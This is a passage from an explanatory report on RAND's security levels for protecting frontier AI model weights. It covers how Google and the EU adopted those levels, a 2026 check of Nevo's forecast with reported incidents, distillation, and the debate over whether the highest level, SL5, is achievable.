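Averages conceal this kind of disagreement. If half the experts gave a vector 1 and the other half gave it 5, the average would be 3, a score none of them chose. RAND's table shows neither the range of opinions on each vector nor how many experts commented. RAND calls the scores a "center of mass" because some experts gave ranges or answered in words. The provisional scores may also have influenced the experts who saw them. The figures for OC4 and OC5 are best read as rough judgements, though the table prints them the same way as the better-supported OC1 figures.

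RAND argues that public cases alone would be a worse guide because they understate what states can do. Advanced attackers often remain in a network for years before anyone notices, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example from codebreaking. Outside researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking encryption in the late 1980s, but IBM later revealed that it had known the method since the mid-1970s and that the NSA had known it even earlier.

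This is a good reason to suspect that the scores for states are too low, though it doesn't show by how much. RAND did disregard scores that known cases contradicted, but this check mainly catches scores that are too low, because a lack of public cases doesn't prove that a state can't carry out an attack.

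## June 2024 to December 2026: how the framework was used and how the forecast held up

RAND meant its levels to give companies and governments a shared way to talk about security. Within two years of the final report, Google had written the levels into its safety policy and European officials were pointing developers to the report. But neither Google's policy nor the European rules require a developer to reach a particular RAND level.

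### Who adopted the levels

Google DeepMind first published a safety framework in May 2024, the same month as RAND's final report. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, lists dangerous abilities that a model might acquire and recommends a security level for each.

| What the model can do | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ |
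| Give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ |
| Speed up AI development well beyond historical rates | SL3 |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | SL4 |

Google added its own level, SL2+, which builds on RAND's SL2 with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to protect against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. RAND designed SL3 to stop these same attackers, but SL2+ does not commit Google to meeting SL3. Google also says it follows RAND's goals and principles rather than the concrete measures. This is a fair use of the report, because RAND offered those measures only as benchmarks, but it means that a Google model at "SL3" need not meet RAND's limits on how many people can copy the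 weights.

In the 2026 version of its framework, Google still recommends stronger security than in the previous one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier version, in which Google recommended plain SL2 for models that could help with biological and similar weapons.

Google stops at SL2+ for such models because it considers the people who would gain most from their help unlikely to be skilled enough to steal them. This is reasonable if the thief is also the eventual user, but less convincing if a more capable thief sells the weights or puts them online. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that states might want the model but expects defenders to use automation too, and judges that higher security would sacrifice too much innovation. The RAND team had instead started with the attackers most able to steal a model.

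The levels don't bind Google. It can accept a lower level if it judges its security adequate, for example because rivals protect similar models no better, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google also says the whole field must take on SL4. There is some logic to this, since securing one company's weights achieves little while an equally capable model is unprotected elsewhere. But if every company measures itself against the others, they can all stay at a low level. Stelling and colleagues gave a similar warning about several companies' policies. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, welcomed SL2+ but objected that Google still relied on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

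California's SB 53 could give such policies some legal force. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own. They add that what counts as a violation remains unclear. It would be hard to show that Google had violated a recommendation it is free not to follow.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is closer to binding law. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer the most advanced models, and a company can meet those duties by signing and following the Code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can also comply in other ways, and the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

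The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires each company that signs to define a "Security Goal" stating which attackers its defences are meant to stop, but it doesn't specify a RAND level. The goal must cover insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which roughly matches OC3, and any others the company should expect given what its models can do. The company decides whether to plan for attacks by states. It must then report to the EU's AI Office on how its measures meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report".

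METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the Code and illustrates what compliance might look like. One version sets RAND's SL3 goal as the minimum level of protection.

The Code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. This test is close to the question Bommasani and colleagues ask about marginal risk.

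### Nevo's two-year forecast

The two years in Nevo's forecast ended around December 2025. By then there was decent evidence that AI models mattered for national security, including in biology, his example.

In May 2025 Anthropic began using its ASL-3 safeguards because its models might help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The safeguards covered the security of the weights and misuse by customers, especially through "universal jailbreaks", which work across a wide range of requests. Other companies took similar steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

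"Could not rule out" is a weak standard, and a cautious company may meet it with a fairly harmless model. The companies also ran the tests and made the decisions themselves. Even so, they were spending money on a danger that Nevo had described in 2023 as a matter for the future. Bengio and colleagues also report, citing security analyses by AI companies, that groups associated with states were using AI tools in cyber operations.

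The US government responded a little after the deadline. Lawfare described the response in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare concluded that a licensing system now existed in practice.

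Officials may have overestimated what the two models could do. But Nevo had predicted that models would become important to national security, and the government plainly thought they had, since it ordered Anthropic to withdraw its best products on those grounds. The controls restricted what Anthropic could release but did nothing directly to protect the weights from theft.

### Whether companies were on track

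Nevo's other prediction, that companies were not on track to protect their weights from the attackers who would soon want them, is much harder to check. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences, so outsiders mostly have to guess.

In February 2024, Jeffrey Ladish estimated in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most laboratories were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. He called this an "informed guess" and said that conversations with Nevo and Lahav had influenced his thinking, so it is not independent support for their view. He thought commercial incentives might carry companies to SL3, and a few to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, which would put the company behind rivals that did not spend the money.

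More recent evidence is less direct. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures RAND recommends at its lower levels for protecting research know-how, so even RAND's researchers seem to have been unsure. In March 2026 a group that includes security staff from the leading laboratories was still working to make SL5, the highest level, possible by 2028 or 2029.

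Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, including measures to prevent model theft. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practice of all twelve would have scored 54 per cent. The scores cover much more than security and measure only companies' written promises. They show that an outsider cannot learn much about a company's security from its framework, but they do not show that the security is poor.

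No theft had been confirmed by December 2025, but that is at most mildly reassuring, since the most capable attackers are also the best at staying hidden. Ladish said in his talk that he expected a state had already stolen some weights, though he gave no evidence of a particular case.

On 9 October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by Ifeng, a Chinese news site.

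In the other incident, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

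Both cases fit RAND's list of attack vectors, one under human intelligence and the other under attacks through suppliers. Neither tested the defences around the weights. A microphone in a meeting room picks up plans and ideas, and a company that follows RAND's advice would keep its weights well away from its payroll software. But the Cathedral intrusion shows that a small company with AI agents can quickly get through the outer defences of a laboratory that takes security seriously. Clinton expected in 2023 that attackers would soon work much faster, and that looks right.

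On balance Nevo was probably right. The companies now have models that they and the government regard as sensitive, and the people trying to build defences against the strongest states think they need two or three more years.

### Other ways to get the same abilities

The case for concentrating on weights was that they are one file and contain nearly everything a thief needs. RAND has since broadened its focus beyond weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published on 20 July 2026 by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo, identified 44 ways techniques and design know-how can leak.

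They report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which shows why this knowledge is worth stealing. Two years at that rate is three halvings, so a developer with the latest methods would need only an eighth of the computing power of one whose methods were two years old. A thief who stole these methods, rather than the weights of a single model, could use less computing power for every later model.

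RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five categories of attacker. These levels build on the ones for weights, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. A company has to protect its weights first and then add further measures. The most important is compartmentalization, dividing up knowledge so that few people or computers hold all of it. The experts RAND consulted rated getting secrets through people as highly feasible for every category of attacker, even amateurs. Employees may also give secrets away by accident at a conference or a party. At ISL4 and ISL5 a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to interfere with daily work more than guarding weights does, and they leave each company to decide which insights are worth the disruption.

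A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in, through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

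Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation, and none of them is neutral. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), an unnamed American official said Washington regarded distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

RAND's 2024 list had included reconstructing a model from its answers. Distillation does not produce an exact copy, but it can pass on a good deal of a model's ability, and no vault or air gap prevents it while the company sells answers to the public. Defences against it include checking who the customers are and looking for suspicious patterns in their requests.

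By December 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only months behind the best models that American companies sold. William Falcon's 2023 prediction that open models would catch up quickly was therefore largely right. The small gap also lowered the value of stealing a model already on sale, since a thief could wait and download a similar one.

This doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only internally, because outsiders can't query it to distil it. Such a model may also be well ahead of anything on the market. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect the value of the most advanced models to come increasingly from doing AI research inside the company, and less from serving customers. Theft would remain the obvious way for outsiders to obtain the capabilities of such models.

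### The dispute over SL5

RAND had said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and might take around five years. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group formed in March 2025 to make SL5 achievable. About a hundred people do its technical work, including government specialists and security engineers from frontier laboratories. The group wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's Jason Clinton and OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, but note that this does not mean the two endorse the whole draft.

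The first version, published in March 2026, focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. The weights would be stored in "Weight Enclaves", isolated systems inside a network with no outside connections. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only code that the company had tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep the weights in even if every other defence failed. Compression research in 2026 has weakened the assumption that such large files are hard to steal, so the limit would need a generous margin. People would have to carry anything too big for the limit out of the building on encrypted storage devices.

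Thiergart and colleagues concede that this last rule might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centres, which have to exchange large amounts of data during training. They speculate that the sites could instead exchange updates by courier once a day. They also list as an open question whether any long-distance connection can be made safe from a state.

The chips are not ready either. According to the draft, the protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends partly on the computer's main processor, and chip makers don't claim that their chips can withstand physical attacks. Nevo made much the same complaint about the H100 in 2024. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, proposes special hardware to guard the weights and calls protecting them from the strongest adversaries "one of the hardest problems in AI security".

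Recommendations also differ on when a company would need SL5. Thiergart and colleagues' main case is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, whereas Google recommends SL4 for a model that can do this. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, so on the Task Force's timetable SL5 could arrive just in time or a year late.

Some people with a security background think SL5 will never be achieved. In an online discussion, one participant defined "state-proof" security as an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years, and said SL5 was roughly the same. A commenter who had worked in formal security replied that no measures could achieve this for a file in use. He also thought companies would never accept the isolation and the control over suppliers that RAND described. In his experience,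 organisations that heard what real security required would refuse, install something much weaker and call it equivalent.

Part of this disagreement is over definitions. The commenter first took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three most important aims of any kind, whereas RAND means the state's most important cyber operations. He kept his view after being corrected, but the standard he criticized is stricter than RAND's definition of SL5, which is cautiously worded and includes no percentage.

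His point about weak substitutes is harder to dismiss, and the Task Force's draft gives it some support. Its physical rules come from the US government's standard for rooms that hold secret material, but the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the building. A five-tier private vetting scheme would replace government security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest feasible private approximation and ask whether it can be enough without government help.

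RAND had examined what that help might look like a few months earlier. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven sets of American security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. Nevo advised on the direction of the research but was not an author. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, was among those who paid for it. The report sets out four options:

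- Congress passes a law that makes security standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models, with inspections, penalties and government teams that test the defences.
- The government buys AI only from developers that meet its standards.
- The industry runs its own certification scheme.
- Companies regulate themselves, and the government shares intelligence and gives them more access to its vetting and testing programmes.

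Mitch and colleagues rated only the compulsory standards as strong enough to defend against states, and expected them to cost the industry the most. They did not recommend one option for everybody, because the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks the models will become. Access to government vetting would address the Task Force's question about staff most directly, without requiring a new regulator. But companies would have to request it, and those with the weakest security may be the least likely to do so.
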